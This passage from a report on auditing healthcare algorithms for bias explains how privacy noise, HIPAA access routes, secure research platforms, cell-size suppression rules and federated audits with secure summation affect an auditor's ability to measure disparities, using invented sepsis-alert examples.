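Their results also apply only to files with few fields, because their basic method adds noise to every combination of characteristics, and 15 fields produce billions of combinations. Their formula implies that at ε = 4, the noise in the count for one racial group would typically be about 9,700 people, even though the neighbourhood has at most 1,500. If the publisher released only the racial totals, the noise would be less than one person. Hospital records have far more than 15 fields, so the problem would be worse for them.

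The census noise itself seems to do little harm to health research. *Differential Privacy Protections in 2020 U.S. Decennial Census Data* (Snoke, Haas and colleagues, 2024) examines how the noise affects BISG, the method that infers race from surnames and addresses, and concludes that the noise does not impede measuring racial and ethnic disparities.

### Correcting for noise

A publisher can disclose how much noise it added without weakening the privacy guarantee, so an analyst can correct for the noise without seeing the original data. Shoham and Ligett (2026), in *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio*, show how to do this when comparing two rates. The ordinary formula for the uncertainty of a ratio includes a term of roughly 1/X for each group, where X is the number of people in that group with the outcome. They add a second term for each group,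 the variance of the noise divided by X².

The table applies their formula to the earlier example, in which an algorithm missed 12 of 60 sick Native American patients and 200 of 2,000 sick White patients. Its missed-case rate was therefore twice as high for Native American patients. The table assumes that the noisy counts happen to equal the true ones.

| Published counts | 95% confidence interval for the ratio |
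|---|---|
| No noise | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| ε = 1 | 1.1 to 3.5 |
| ε = 0.5 | 1.0 to 4.0 |
| ε = 0.1 | 0.2 to 21 |

At ε = 1 the auditor can still conclude that the algorithm misses more Native American patients. At ε = 0.5 the result is borderline, and at ε = 0.1 the auditor can't tell either way. Shoham and Ligett argue that noise matters most where the original numbers were already too small to support a firm conclusion.

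An auditor who ignored the noise would use the formula behind the first row at every setting and raise false alarms. Xu and Zhang advise that a significant gap in noisy data is at least as valid as one in the original data, but this holds only if the analysis allows for the noise. *Differentially Private Linear Regression and Synthetic Data Generation with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) reports that the standard calculation gives intervals that contain the true value too rarely, and offers a corrected one. Asiaee and Pal (2026), in *Noise-Calibrated Inference from Differentially Private Sufficient Statistics in Exponential Families*, warn of the same error when analysts treat differentially private synthetic records as real. They also prove that some loss of precision is unavoidable, so a correction can help an auditor state the uncertainty accurately but can't restore the lost precision.

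### Correcting for removed data

Deleted values are harder to correct for because they are rarely missing at random. An auditor can work out the range of possible answers only if they know how many values are missing. Suppose 50 American Indian patients became ill and the hospital deleted the race of 10 of them. Among the 40 whose race remains, the algorithm missed 12, or 30%. The true miss rate for all 50 must lie between 24% (12 of 50) and 44% (22 of 50).

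An auditor who knew that the bureau had swapped 20% of records at random could correct for the swapping in the example above, working back from 33% to 40%. But the bureau keeps its exact procedure secret because it found that disclosing it could help people re-identify residents.

Researchers may need to know more than the name of an anonymisation method to choose a correction for the bias it introduces. *Subtle biases introduced in equity studies through data anonymization* (Fazendeiro, Prata and Ferrão, 2025) examines Brazilian university students' exam records anonymised with software that offers differential privacy. The software samples records at random and then applies k-anonymity, so its output has the faults that come from removing data. The file shrank from 361,587 records to 215,097. Its overall structure survived, but some minority groups disappeared or were misrepresented. The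 privacy guarantee was also weak, because δ was 0.01, over 3,000 times the usual value of one divided by the number of records.

A publisher can test in advance whether auditors will still be able to detect disparities after the data are anonymised. Before Airbnb measured disparities in booking success, it simulated gaps of known size, anonymised the simulated data and checked how often its analysis detected the gaps. A hospital could do the same with its own records and publish the smallest gap that an auditor could expect to detect for each racial group.

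## Legal access to records that are not de-identified

An auditor could avoid the distortions of de-identified data by working with a hospital's original records. Under HIPAA, the hospital can share protected health information for research if each patient gives permission, if a review board waives that requirement, or if the researcher signs a contract for a limited data set. The hospital can also audit the algorithm with its own staff or hire an outsider to do it.

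The table shows the most detail each route allows, with a Safe Harbor file for comparison.

| Field | Safe Harbor file | Limited data set | Patient permission, waiver, hospital's own audit or hired auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, sex, diagnoses, scores and alerts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dates and times | Year only | Yes | Yes |
| Ages over 89 | One merged category | Yes | Yes |
| Home area | First three ZIP digits in most cases | Town and full ZIP code | Street address |
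| Names, record numbers and Social Security numbers | No | No | Yes, if the work needs them |

### Permission from each patient

A patient can sign an authorisation that lets the hospital disclose their records for a particular study. This suits a clinical trial, where researchers meet the participants. NIH, the federal medical research agency, notes in a factsheet on the Privacy Rule that health services researchers often use databases of thousands or even millions of records, so contacting everyone may be impracticable or impossible.

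The patients who sign may also differ from those who don't. In the earlier example of a sepsis alert, patients from poor neighbourhoods waited five hours on average and everyone else waited two. Suppose half of the patients from poor neighbourhoods waited three hours and half waited seven. Suppose also that 60% of those who waited three hours sign, but only 20% of those who waited seven, perhaps because more of them died or are still ill. The average wait among signers is then four hours, so the auditor would measure a gap of two hours instead of three.

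A separate provision covers patients who have died. The hospital can share their records without a board's approval if the researcher states that the study concerns only people who have died and needs their PHI. The hospital may also ask for proof of the deaths. An auditor could use this provision to compare delays among patients who died of sepsis, but could not learn whether a faster alert helped others survive.

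### A waiver from a review board

A researcher can instead ask a board to waive authorisation. The board may be an institutional review board, which reviews the ethics of research, or a privacy board, which reviews privacy risks. eCFR's *Uses and disclosures for which an authorization or opportunity to agree* lists what the board must find to grant the waiver. The right-hand column shows how the sepsis auditor might meet each condition.

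| The board must find that | The sepsis auditor could answer that |
|---|---|
| The risk to privacy is no more than minimal, given plans to protect the identifiers and destroy them as early as possible, and a written promise not to reuse or pass on the PHI except in a few permitted cases | The team will store addresses separately, convert them to neighbourhood labels and then delete them |
| The research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver | The study covers thousands of past patients, and many have moved or died |
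| The research could not practicably go ahead without PHI | A Safe Harbor file lacks the hours and the neighbourhoods |

The requirement to destroy identifiers makes a waiver easier to obtain for a single study than for continuous monitoring, which needs new records every month. The board can let researchers keep identifiers longer for a health or research reason.

A privacy board must include at least one person with no ties to the hospital, the researchers or the study's sponsor, and no member may review a project in which they have a conflict of interest. If the privacy risk is minimal, the chair can approve the waiver without a full meeting. According to HHS's guidance *Research Uses and Disclosures*, one board's approval is enough, and the board may belong to the hospital, to the researcher's institution or to neither. HHS also tells boards to use their own judgement about whether a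 study meets the criteria, so two boards could decide differently on the same audit.

Waivers can cover very large studies. The researchers who measured delays in race data for 5.3 million patients worked under one.

Before writing a protocol, an auditor can also ask to look through PHI at the hospital to plan the study. The auditor must state that the review is only for preparation and must not take any PHI away. This can save months of work, because the auditor can check whether the hospital recorded the time of each alert, or how many Native American patients had sepsis, before applying for a waiver.

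### A limited data set

A limited data set is PHI without 16 kinds of direct identifier, all of which are on the Safe Harbor list. It can keep dates, ages over 89, towns, ZIP codes and a code that links one patient's records. HIPAA allows hospitals to share it for research, public health or health care operations without a board's approval. A university may still need to review the study under separate rules on human subjects, though NIH notes that those rules often do not apply to existing records if the researcher cannot tell whose they are.

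The researcher must sign a data use agreement that limits who may use the data and for what. According to the eCFR, the researcher must also agree to protect the data, report any use the agreement does not allow, hold any agents to the same terms, and not identify or contact the patients. If the hospital learns of a pattern of serious violations, it must try to stop them. If that fails, it must stop sharing the data and report the problem to HHS.

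For the sepsis audit, a limited data set restores the hours and five-digit ZIP codes that Safe Harbor removes. It also keeps the real dates instead of shifted ones, so Hale's record would correctly show a Friday night and Moss's a date before the vendor's update.

The home area is the weak point, because a ZIP code can contain both poor and well-off streets. Suppose 80% of the sepsis patients in Hale's ZIP code and 10% of those in Moss's come from poor neighbourhoods. The average delays would be 4.4 and 2.3 hours, so the auditor would measure a gap of 2.1 hours instead of three. Nine-digit ZIP codes could reduce this error because they often cover a single block or building, and NIH gives them as an example of the detail that a limited data set can provide.

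The hospital can also have a business associate convert the addresses first. HHS allows this in its *Limited Data Set* answers, where a researcher needs counties but the hospital has only postal addresses. The same approach would probably work for census tracts, because the rule requires removing postal addresses but does not mention tracts.

A limited data set does not help much when patients' race is missing. Like a Safe Harbor file, it lacks the surnames and street addresses that BISG needs to estimate race, and the data use agreement forbids contacting patients to ask.

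### The hospital's own audit

Under HIPAA, a hospital can check its own algorithm without board approval or a data use agreement. eCFR's *Definitions* lists quality assessment, the evaluation of outcomes and auditing among "health care operations", for which a hospital may use PHI without patients' permission. The hospital can use every field in its records, including street addresses and doctors' notes.

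Quality studies count as operations only if their primary purpose is not to produce generalisable knowledge. A hospital that measures delays by neighbourhood to fix its own sepsis alert is doing quality work. If its main aim is to learn whether such alerts fail poor patients across the country, the study is research and needs one of the research routes.

The boundary between quality work and research is unclear because a hospital may learn something from its own audit that other hospitals would want to know. Under HHS guidance on human-subjects research, a plan to publish does not by itself turn quality work into research. That guidance covers different rules, but HIPAA's test also depends on the purpose of the work, so a hospital has good grounds to publish what it finds. It should still consult an ethics board if the study has a second aim. NIH warns that a study can be quality work under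 HIPAA and research under the human-subjects rules, which do not depend on which purpose is primary.

### An outside auditor working for the hospital

An outside auditor can do the same work by contracting with the hospital as a business associate. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) lists data analysis, quality assurance and consulting among the services that business associates provide. The auditor could then use addresses and exact times to measure the full three-hour gap.

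Business associates can also pool PHI from several clients for analyses that relate to those clients' operations. This could allow audits of small groups. In the earlier example from Texas, 40 hospitals each treated eight American Indian patients, too few for any one hospital to audit. An auditor under contract to all 40 could analyse the 320 patients together, with race still in their records.

The disadvantage is that the auditor is less independent. The hospital decides whether to hire the auditor, what the contract covers and, unless the auditor negotiates otherwise, whether anyone else sees the results. An auditor who wants to publish should negotiate permission before starting work. HHS lets the parties combine a business associate agreement with a data use agreement, so under one contract the auditor could convert addresses to neighbourhoods for the hospital and then keep only a limited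 data set for research.

The table compares the routes for the invented sepsis alert, where the true gap is three hours.

| Route | Who must agree | Gap the auditor would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor file | The hospital | None, because the hours are missing |
| Patient authorisation | The hospital and each patient | 2 hours, if patients who waited longest rarely sign |
| Limited data set | The hospital | 2.1 hours with five-digit ZIP codes |
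| Waiver | The hospital and a board | 3 hours |
| Hospital's own audit | The hospital | 3 hours |
| Hired auditor | The hospital | 3 hours |

A waiver is the best route for an independent auditor who needs street addresses. For many other audits, a limited data set would be good enough and much quicker to arrange. In this example, the error from using a limited data set also makes the gap look smaller, so an auditor who found a two-hour gap could be fairly confident that the problem was real.

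### Regulators, courts and manufacturers

Government agencies have more legal access to records than researchers do. A hospital may disclose PHI, without a waiver or the patients' permission, to an agency that oversees the health system or enforces civil rights laws. HIPAA's definition of such an agency includes people who work for it under contract. A state civil rights office with the legal authority to investigate a hospital's sepsis alert could therefore hire an academic to analyse the hospital's records. HIPAA permits this disclosure but does not require it, though the agency may have its own legal power to demand the records.

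Patients who sue a hospital for discrimination can seek records through the court. Without a court order, the hospital needs assurance that the plaintiffs have tried to notify the patients whose records they are requesting or to obtain a protective order. Such an order allows the parties to use the PHI only for the case and requires them to return or destroy it afterwards, so an expert witness could not keep the records for a research paper.

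If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates an algorithm as a medical device, the hospital may also share PHI with the manufacturer to monitor the algorithm's safety and effectiveness. HIPAA has no equivalent provision for independent researchers. The manufacturer may therefore be able to get the records more easily than a researcher who wants to check its claims.

### The minimum necessary rule

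Hospitals and their business associates must also make reasonable efforts to limit PHI to the minimum necessary for the purpose (Bricker Graydon, *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*). This rule does not apply to disclosures that patients have authorised.

The rule does not single out race, sex or any other demographic field. What counts as necessary depends on the purpose, and a bias audit cannot compare racial groups without knowing patients' race. A hospital that removed race from the audit's data as "more than the minimum" would therefore be misapplying the rule. It would have a better case for removing race from data requested only to count how many alerts the system sent each day.

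The rule limits speculative requests. The sepsis auditor can justify asking for each patient's race, home area, and times of symptoms and alerts, but probably not for an unrelated psychiatric history. A hospital may not disclose an entire medical record unless someone specifically justifies the need for all of it.

This is a greater problem for auditors who want to explain a gap than for those who want to detect one. Modenesi and colleagues used 148 facts about each patient to find out where a score went wrong, and they could not have known in advance which would matter. Such an auditor could request the larger set from the start and explain why the analysis needs it, or detect the gap with a few fields and then request more.

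If a board has approved a waiver, its documents must briefly describe the PHI it found necessary. HHS confirms that the hospital may rely on those documents where that is reasonable, and need not work out the minimum necessary PHI itself. A researcher whose waiver lists race and neighbourhood therefore has a strong answer to a privacy officer who objects to those fields.

### Data open only to hospital employees

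The hospital can still refuse a researcher who meets every condition, because a board's waiver removes only the need for patients' permission.

In *Health Data Platforms*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer describe a project to build an algorithm that would help emergency doctors decide whom to test for a heart attack, using records from a large academic hospital. Both were professors at the same university, but only the one who was also on the hospital's payroll could open the records. Any analyst they added had to become an employee of the hospital system, so they had to obtain grant money and hold it there.

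Besides getting access, the team spent years finding, cleaning and extracting the data. The hospital had stored its heart tracings as images in PDF files, so the researchers had to write software to turn the images back into numbers.

The project took over eight years. Mullainathan and Obermeyer call the access restrictions a major reason, though they add in a footnote that they themselves were even more to blame. The results suggest that such delays can harm patients, since doctors had tested only 38.3% of the patients whom the algorithm placed in the top tenth for risk.

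HIPAA did not require the hospital to limit access to its employees. The hospital could have shared the records with both professors under a waiver or sent them a limited data set. Mullainathan and Obermeyer say such restrictions are the norm, but they cite no survey to support this. Their account is best read as detailed evidence about one hospital from people with wide experience of other hospitals.

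They also argue that privacy cannot be the only barrier, because hospitals can already de-identify data or let researchers use a secure system. They think the main problem is incentives. Shared data benefit patients, hospitals and companies in the long run, but no single hospital gains enough to justify the expense of preparing its data.

Both have a financial interest in this argument. They co-founded and hold equity in Dandelion Health, which leases access to de-identified hospital data to developers of medical AI. If the main obstacle is that nobody has a reason to share data, a company that gives hospitals a reason looks like the solution.

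The argument is still plausible, and it probably applies more strongly to bias audits than to the research it was originally about. A hospital that shares data for a new heart test may get a better test, while one that shares data for an audit may get bad publicity, a lawsuit or a dispute with its software supplier. The researcher gets most of the credit for the audit.

### Vendor contracts

Contracts with technology companies can prevent even a willing hospital from sharing its data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer report that hospitals store scans and heart tracings in many vendors' systems, under contracts that often charge the hospital a high fee per image to retrieve its own data. At a hypothetical fee of $1 per image, retrieving 200,000 x-rays to audit an algorithm that reads them would cost $200,000. The two researchers also report that many hospitals delete or overwrite old data because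 they believe they lack storage space, and auditors can't recover those records.

A contract might also restrict what a hospital can reveal about a product's performance. A federal rule, 45 CFR 170.403, limits such clauses for certified health record software. Developers generally may not stop customers from discussing the software's usability or security, or their experience of using it, although developers can protect some intellectual property. At least some customers have also been able to test a vendor's algorithms and publish poor results, as in the independent tests of Epic's prediction tools described earlier.

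These rules protect the right to speak about a product, but they do not require a vendor to give an outside auditor its code, its training data or a copy of the algorithm to test. A hospital has the most power to obtain these before it buys the product, when it can make access for auditors a condition of the contract.

### Section 1557 and hospitals' duty to look for bias

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, which include almost every hospital. In 2024, HHS added a provision on "patient care decision support tools", 45 CFR 92.210. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that the term covers both software and paper tools, such as a flowchart for sorting emergency patients.

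Under the provision, a hospital must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or another protected characteristic as an input. It must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that using them will lead to discrimination. Hospitals had to comply by 1 May 2025.

A hospital's duty to identify tools depends on an algorithm's inputs, but bias may be visible only in its outputs. The care-management algorithm in the 2019 audit used age and sex, so a hospital would have had to identify it. But it did not use race, and checking its inputs would have given no sign of the racial disparity. The general ban on discrimination also covers tools that don't use traits such as race, age or sex, but a hospital has no specific duty to look for those tools. The provision also doesn't require a hospital to calculate error rates by group, publish its findings or let an outsider repeat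 the work.

In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that covered gender identity. HHS's notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not list Section 92.210 among the affected provisions and states that the rest of the rule remains in force.

It is less clear how actively HHS will enforce the duty. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*, written before the compliance date, reports that HHS had removed several online compliance resources and reorganised its staff, which left its intentions uncertain. The June 2026 notice confirms that the law still applies but announces no enforcement on decision tools.

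Surveys do not yet show whether the duty has changed what hospitals do. The latest national figures, from Chang and colleagues, are for 2024, before the compliance date, so they provide a baseline for judging the rule. Based on these figures, only an estimated 53% of all hospitals both used predictive AI and had checked at least some of it for bias.

### The end of federal model cards

HHS has also carried out its plan to drop model cards for AI tools in certified health record software. From January 2025, developers had to use these cards to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool they supplied with the software. These included who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, training data, known risks and performance, according to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. In a letter about the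 proposal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels.

HHS published the final HTI-5 rule on 28 October 2026. The original proposal would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). The final version removes only 14, but it still abolishes the model cards (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026). Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027.

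HHS justifies the change by saying that certification rules impose costs on developers and discourage competition. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the rule, argues that developers will have more time to meet hospitals' needs and hospitals will have more products to choose from. Developers can still provide the same information voluntarily, and a large hospital system may be able to insist on it.

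The change makes Section 1557 harder to comply with, especially for small hospitals. Hospitals must still try to find out which of their tools use race, sex or age, but developers no longer have a federal duty to provide the information that would help.

The loss affects outside auditors less directly, because developers had to give model cards only to users of the software, not to the public. The cards also contained no patient records, so nobody could have used them to measure a missed-case rate. An auditor could have used them to learn which patients a tool was built for and whether the developer had tested it on groups like those at the hospital, which helps in deciding what to audit first.

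### The Justice Department's bulk data rule

De-identified records that HIPAA no longer covers can still fall under another federal law. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule, 28 CFR Part 202, has restricted transactions that give access to Americans' bulk sensitive data to certain foreign countries, such as China and Russia, or to people and organisations tied to them. Health data count as bulk when they cover more than 10,000 people within 12 months, even if the data are anonymised, de-identified or encrypted.

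The Justice Department's rule is meant to protect national security, so it does not restrict an audit by researchers who all work in the United States for American institutions. It could affect an international team. If a hospital licensed a Safe Harbor file on 50,000 patients to a group that includes a university in Beijing, HIPAA would not restrict the transfer, but the Justice Department's rule might prohibit it unless an exemption applied, such as the one for federally funded research. A hospital therefore has to check who will receive a large file, and where they are, even after removing every identifier on HIPAA's list.

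## Secure platforms and audits run where the data are held

A hospital or government agency can let outside researchers analyse detailed records without giving them a copy. On a secure platform, researchers log in to a computing environment that the data holder controls and take away only their results. In a federated audit, they send code to each hospital, which runs it on its own records and returns totals.

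### How a secure platform works

All of Us, an NIH-funded research programme, runs a typical secure platform called the Researcher Workbench. Volunteers across the United States give the programme their health records, survey answers, physical measurements and genetic data. Its 2026 release covers more than 747,000 people, nearly 482,000 of them with linked health records, according to Becaris Publishing. Pharmacy Times (2026) reports that funding cuts have affected enrolment and data collection, so later releases may grow more slowly.

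An institution must sign an agreement with the programme before its researchers can apply, according to ORAU's *Gaining Access to the Researcher Workbench*. Each researcher then registers, proves their identity, completes training and signs a code of conduct.

Under its *Data and Statistics Dissemination Policy*, the All of Us Research Program publishes the purpose of each project and information about the people working on it. Researchers can view individual records on the platform but must not download, copy or screenshot them. They are responsible for keeping small patient counts out of anything they publish. The *All of Us Agreements and Policy Glossary* describes a board that audits projects and reviews possible violations.

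Most researchers who use identifiable insurance records from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) work in the agency's Virtual Research Data Center. A reviewer there examines every file before the researcher can download it, according to the Chronic Conditions Warehouse's *Data Output Review Process* (2022). Each project can submit three requests a week and usually gets an answer within two business days. Reviewers most often reject files because they contain personal identifiers, small counts, or values that belong to a single patient, such as the highest bill in the sample.

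### MIMIC, All of Us and Medicare compared

PhysioNet, which hosts the MIMIC family of Boston hospital databases, vets users, requires training and has them sign a data use agreement, but then lets them download the files (PhysioNet, *Latest News*). MIMIC is therefore not on a secure platform in this strict sense.

| | MIMIC | All of Us | Medicare research environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | One Boston hospital | Volunteers across the US | People insured by Medicare or Medicaid |
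| Who may enter | Approved individuals | Approved individuals whose institution has an agreement | Researchers and companies with an approved study |
| Home area | None | State or three-digit ZIP code | Full ZIP code |
| Dates | Shifted | Shifted or real, depending on the tier | Real |
| Cost | Free | Free to join, but users pay for computing after the first $300 | At least $35,000 in the first year |
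| Smallest patient count in published results | No fixed minimum | 21 | 11 |
| Can users download records? | Yes | No | No |

All three include race and sex. All of Us offers individual records at two main levels of detail, which the program's *Participant Privacy Protections* lists field by field. The Registered Tier shifts each participant's dates back by a random number of days, up to a year, and gives race only in broad categories. The Controlled Tier keeps the real dates of medical events and includes subgroups such as Hmong or Filipino. Both tiers leave out doctors' notes and the diagnosis codes for motor vehicle accidents, which an attacker could match to local news.

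The Controlled Tier is unusually good for checking race data because it includes both the race participants report and the race in their health records. An auditor can compare racial groups using each version and see whether recording errors changed the gap. Neither tier identifies areas small enough to compare neighbourhoods, but both include household income, so an auditor could group patients by income instead of address to check whether an algorithm works worse for poor patients.

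In versions 7 and 8 of the Controlled Tier, the All of Us data keep the race of American Indian and Alaska Native participants but replace their ZIP code with 000, according to the All of Us Research Program's *Accessing geolocation data*. An auditor can compare these participants with other groups nationally but cannot compare them with one another across ZIP regions. The Texas hospital file instead removes a patient's race when few others at the hospital share it.

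The Medicare environment has the most geographic detail but is slow and expensive to enter. CMS's *Data Available to Researchers* puts the wait for identifiable files at three to five months. A limited data set takes two to three weeks, and researchers receive the files directly. CMS's *Chronic Conditions Warehouse (CCW) Virtual Research Data Center (VRDC) Fees* (2026) lists a first-year price of $35,000 for one researcher, or $40,000 with R and Python, programming languages an auditor would probably need to run an AI model. A second researcher on the $40,000 plan adds $22,000, and the monthly data needed to monitor an algorithm month by month adds $15,000.

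In February 2024, CMS proposed to move all research on its identifiable files into this environment. AcademyHealth, a health researchers' association that campaigned against the plan, argued that the cost and disruption would harm hundreds of projects. CMS has postponed the move indefinitely, according to ResDAC's *News updates from CMS*, so some researchers can still keep the files at their own institutions. Since 11 August 2026, ResDAC's *Updated Security Requirements* (2026) has required them to meet newer security standards and destroy the physical media within 90 days of shipment.

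Mullainathan and Obermeyer helped to create another platform, the non-profit Nightingale Open Science, which focuses on medical images. They write that it links x-rays, heart tracings and other images to what later happened to the patients, and offers the de-identified data on a secure cloud platform. Its partners in the San Francisco Bay Area were a leading academic hospital and a county system with far fewer resources. An auditor could use data from two such partners to check whether an algorithm that reads x-rays works equally well in both.

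None of these platforms gives an auditor a vendor's algorithm or its past scores. MIMIC's rules also make it harder to audit commercial language models, which usually run on the vendor's computers. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) prohibits users from sharing the data with third parties, including by sending the data to an online model. It strongly recommends models that researchers can run on their own machines.

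### Who gets to use the data

The Justice Department's rule on bulk data has narrowed access since 2025. PhysioNet's *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* (2025) announced that certain datasets were closed to people in, or affiliated with, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) bars institutions in the same six countries from NIH's controlled-access repositories.

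Open data may still bring in researchers who could not get records from a hospital. *Diversity and inclusion* (Charpignon, Celi and colleagues, 2024) compared 2,307 papers on AI in critical care that used the shared databases MIMIC or eICU with 2,912 that used private hospital data, all dating from 2010 to 2022.

| Share of authors | Open data | Private data |
|---|---|---|
| Based in low- and middle-income countries | 6.7% | 3.5% |
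| Based at minority-serving institutions (US authors only) | 8.6% | 5.6% |
| Women, judging by first names | 27.8% | 30.8% |

US papers that used open data were also more likely to have a first author from a minority-serving institution (7.9%) than those that used private data (4.7%). They were no more likely to have a woman as first author.

The finding on poorer countries is less certain than the table suggests. About 36% of the open-data papers lacked full information on where their authors worked, compared with about 7% of the private-data papers. Of the open-data papers with full information, 10.1% had at least one author from a low- or middle-income country, compared with 6.2% of the private-data papers. When Charpignon and colleagues assumed that none of the papers with missing information had such an author, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

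The two sets of papers also came from different searches. The private-data papers came from PubMed, which mainly lists journal articles, while 29% of the open-data papers were on three preprint servers, where researchers can post work without a journal's approval. Some of the difference may therefore reflect where people publish rather than which data they can get. Celi, one of the researchers, helped create MIMIC-IV.

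The pattern is still plausible, because researchers can use a free database without working at the hospital or having a colleague who does. But PhysioNet has since blocked access from several middle-income countries, so the advantage may be smaller today. The study also did not test whether a more varied group of researchers finds more bias in algorithms.

### What export checks do to a small group's results

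In the earlier example, an algorithm missed 12 of 60 sick Native American patients (20%) and 200 of 2,000 sick White patients (10%). A secure platform's minimum count determines whether an auditor using the platform can publish the 20% rate.

| Platform's rule | What the auditor can publish | What readers can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 12 of 60 | The rate is 20% |
| Medicare: no counts from 1 to 10 | 12 of 60 | The rate is 20% |
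| All of Us: no counts from 1 to 20 | "20 or fewer" of 60 | The rate is between 2% and 33% |

Under the All of Us rule, readers could not tell whether the algorithm performs better or worse for Native American patients than for White patients. The programme can grant exceptions but expects them to be rare. Another part of the policy bars only counts "fewer than 20", so it is unclear whether a count of exactly 20 is allowed.

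The Medicare reviewers reject any difference between groups if one of the groups is too small to report, so the auditor cannot avoid the problem by publishing only the 10-point gap.

These minimums can make algorithms look worse for small groups than they are. In a group with 60 sick patients, an auditor following the Medicare rule can publish a miss rate of 20% (12 patients) but not one of 10% (six patients). Even if the true rate is 20%, the auditor would by chance find 10 or fewer missed patients about a third of the time and have to withhold the result. Across many audits of groups like this one, the rates that could be published would average about 23%.

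Merging categories to hide a number can also hide a pattern. ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024) gives an invented example of cancer patients with diabetes, 200 of them White and 400 Black. The table below shows the example's original percentages and the version that complies with the policy.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Stage II | 36% | 48.2% |
| Stage III | 4% | 1.75% |
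| Stages II and III merged | 40% | 50% |

The stage III figures break the rule because they reveal counts of eight and seven. The original shows that White patients were more than twice as likely to have stage III cancer, but the merged version shows only that Black patients were more likely to have cancer beyond stage I.

Audits of delays face stricter export review than audits of errors. CMS's export advice tells researchers not to submit medians for samples of fewer than 50 patients. The 2022 review guide gives 500 patients, with no subgroup under 100, as an example of a large enough sample, but leaves the decision to the reviewer. An auditor with data on 60 Native American sepsis patients might therefore be unable to publish the patients' median wait for an alert, though the average wait would be easier to get approved.

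An auditor can work out in advance how large a group these rules require. Publishing a miss rate of 20% requires at least 55 sick patients in the group under the Medicare rule and 105 under the All of Us rule. For a rate of 10%, the minimums double to 110 and 210.

### A federated audit of three hospitals

A single hospital often has too few patients from a small group for an audit, and several hospitals may not want to put their records on one platform. A federated audit lets them combine counts instead of records. The auditor writes the code and tests it on synthetic records. Analysts at each hospital check that the code performs only the agreed calculation, then run it and return the results.

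In the table, three invented hospitals have produced the totals from the example above.

| Hospital | Native American patients who became ill | Missed | White patients who became ill | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 9 | 1 | 1,200 | 96 |
| Birch | 15 | 3 | 500 | 50 |
| Cedar | 36 | 8 | 300 | 54 |
| Total | 60 | 12 (20%) | 2,000 | 200 (10%) |

Under the Medicare rule, none of the hospitals could publish its own count of missed Native American patients, but their total of 12 is large enough to publish.

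The totals are correct but can mislead, because some of the 10-point gap comes from where people were treated. The algorithm missed 18% of White patients at Cedar, where most of the Native American patients were treated, compared with 8% at Alder. To measure this effect, each hospital can calculate how many of its Native American patients the algorithm would have missed at the hospital's own White rate. The results are 0.7 at Alder, 1.5 at Birch and 6.5 at Cedar, for a total of 8.7 out of 60, or 14.5%. Differences between hospitals therefore account for 4.5 points of the gap, and the other 5.5 points reflect differences within hospitals.

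Counts are enough for many other measures. To check calibration, each hospital counts how many patients at each score became ill. The same counts give the AUROC for a score with few possible values. SOFA-2 runs from 0 to 24, so for each group a hospital would return 25 counts for patients who died and 25 for those who survived. From these counts, the auditor could calculate exactly the same AUROC as from the pooled records.

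Even if the records stay at the hospital, a research audit that uses PHI needs a waiver of patient authorization or another basis that HIPAA permits for research. HIPAA's research conditions apply to a hospital's own use of PHI as well as to disclosure.

The manufacturer checked the 2019 care-management audit against its own records, a simple version of this arrangement with a single data holder. The researchers needed the manufacturer's cooperation but not access to those records.

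### How secure summation hides each hospital's count

Cedar might not want the auditor or the other hospitals to know that the algorithm missed eight of its Native American patients. With secure summation, the auditor can learn the total of 12 without learning any hospital's count.

Each pair of hospitals privately agrees on a random number from 0 to 999, called a mask. One hospital in the pair adds the mask to its count and the other subtracts it. Suppose Alder and Birch agree on 412, Alder and Cedar on 275, and Birch and Cedar on 690.

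| Hospital | True count | Calculation | Number sent to the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1 | 1 + 412 + 275 | 688 |
| Birch | 3 | 3 − 412 + 690 | 281 |
| Cedar | 8 | 8 − 275 − 690 = −957, then add 1,000 | 43 |

The hospitals add or subtract 1,000 whenever a result falls outside 0 to 999. The auditor adds the three numbers to get 1,012 and drops the thousand, which leaves 12. Each mask has been added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel. The method works for any total below 1,000, and the hospitals can use a larger range for larger counts.

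Nobody can work out Alder's count from 688 alone, because any other count would have produced the same number with a different mask. The hospitals could combine the expected numbers of missed patients in the same way, so the auditor could separate the two parts of the gap without seeing any single hospital's results.

Secure summation does not protect the total. If Alder and Birch share their counts with each other, they can subtract them from the total of 12 and learn that Cedar missed eight. The auditor could learn the same thing by running the audit again without Cedar, which would give a total of four. The hospitals can prevent this by refusing to repeat the calculation with a different set of participants, or by adding the noise used in differential privacy.

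### What the auditor cannot see

An auditor with the raw records can look at odd cases and trace mistakes. In a federated audit, the auditor sees only totals, so an error at one hospital may go unnoticed. For example, if Birch's software recorded when a nurse opened an alert instead of when the algorithm sent it, the audit code would still run and produce a plausible average delay.

Differences in how hospitals record race are a particular danger. Suppose Cedar's intake form has no Native American option and its clerks choose "Other". The audit would then lose 36 of the 60 Native American patients, all from Cedar, where the algorithm performs worst. It would show that the algorithm missed four of 24 Native American patients (17%) instead of 12 of 60 (20%).

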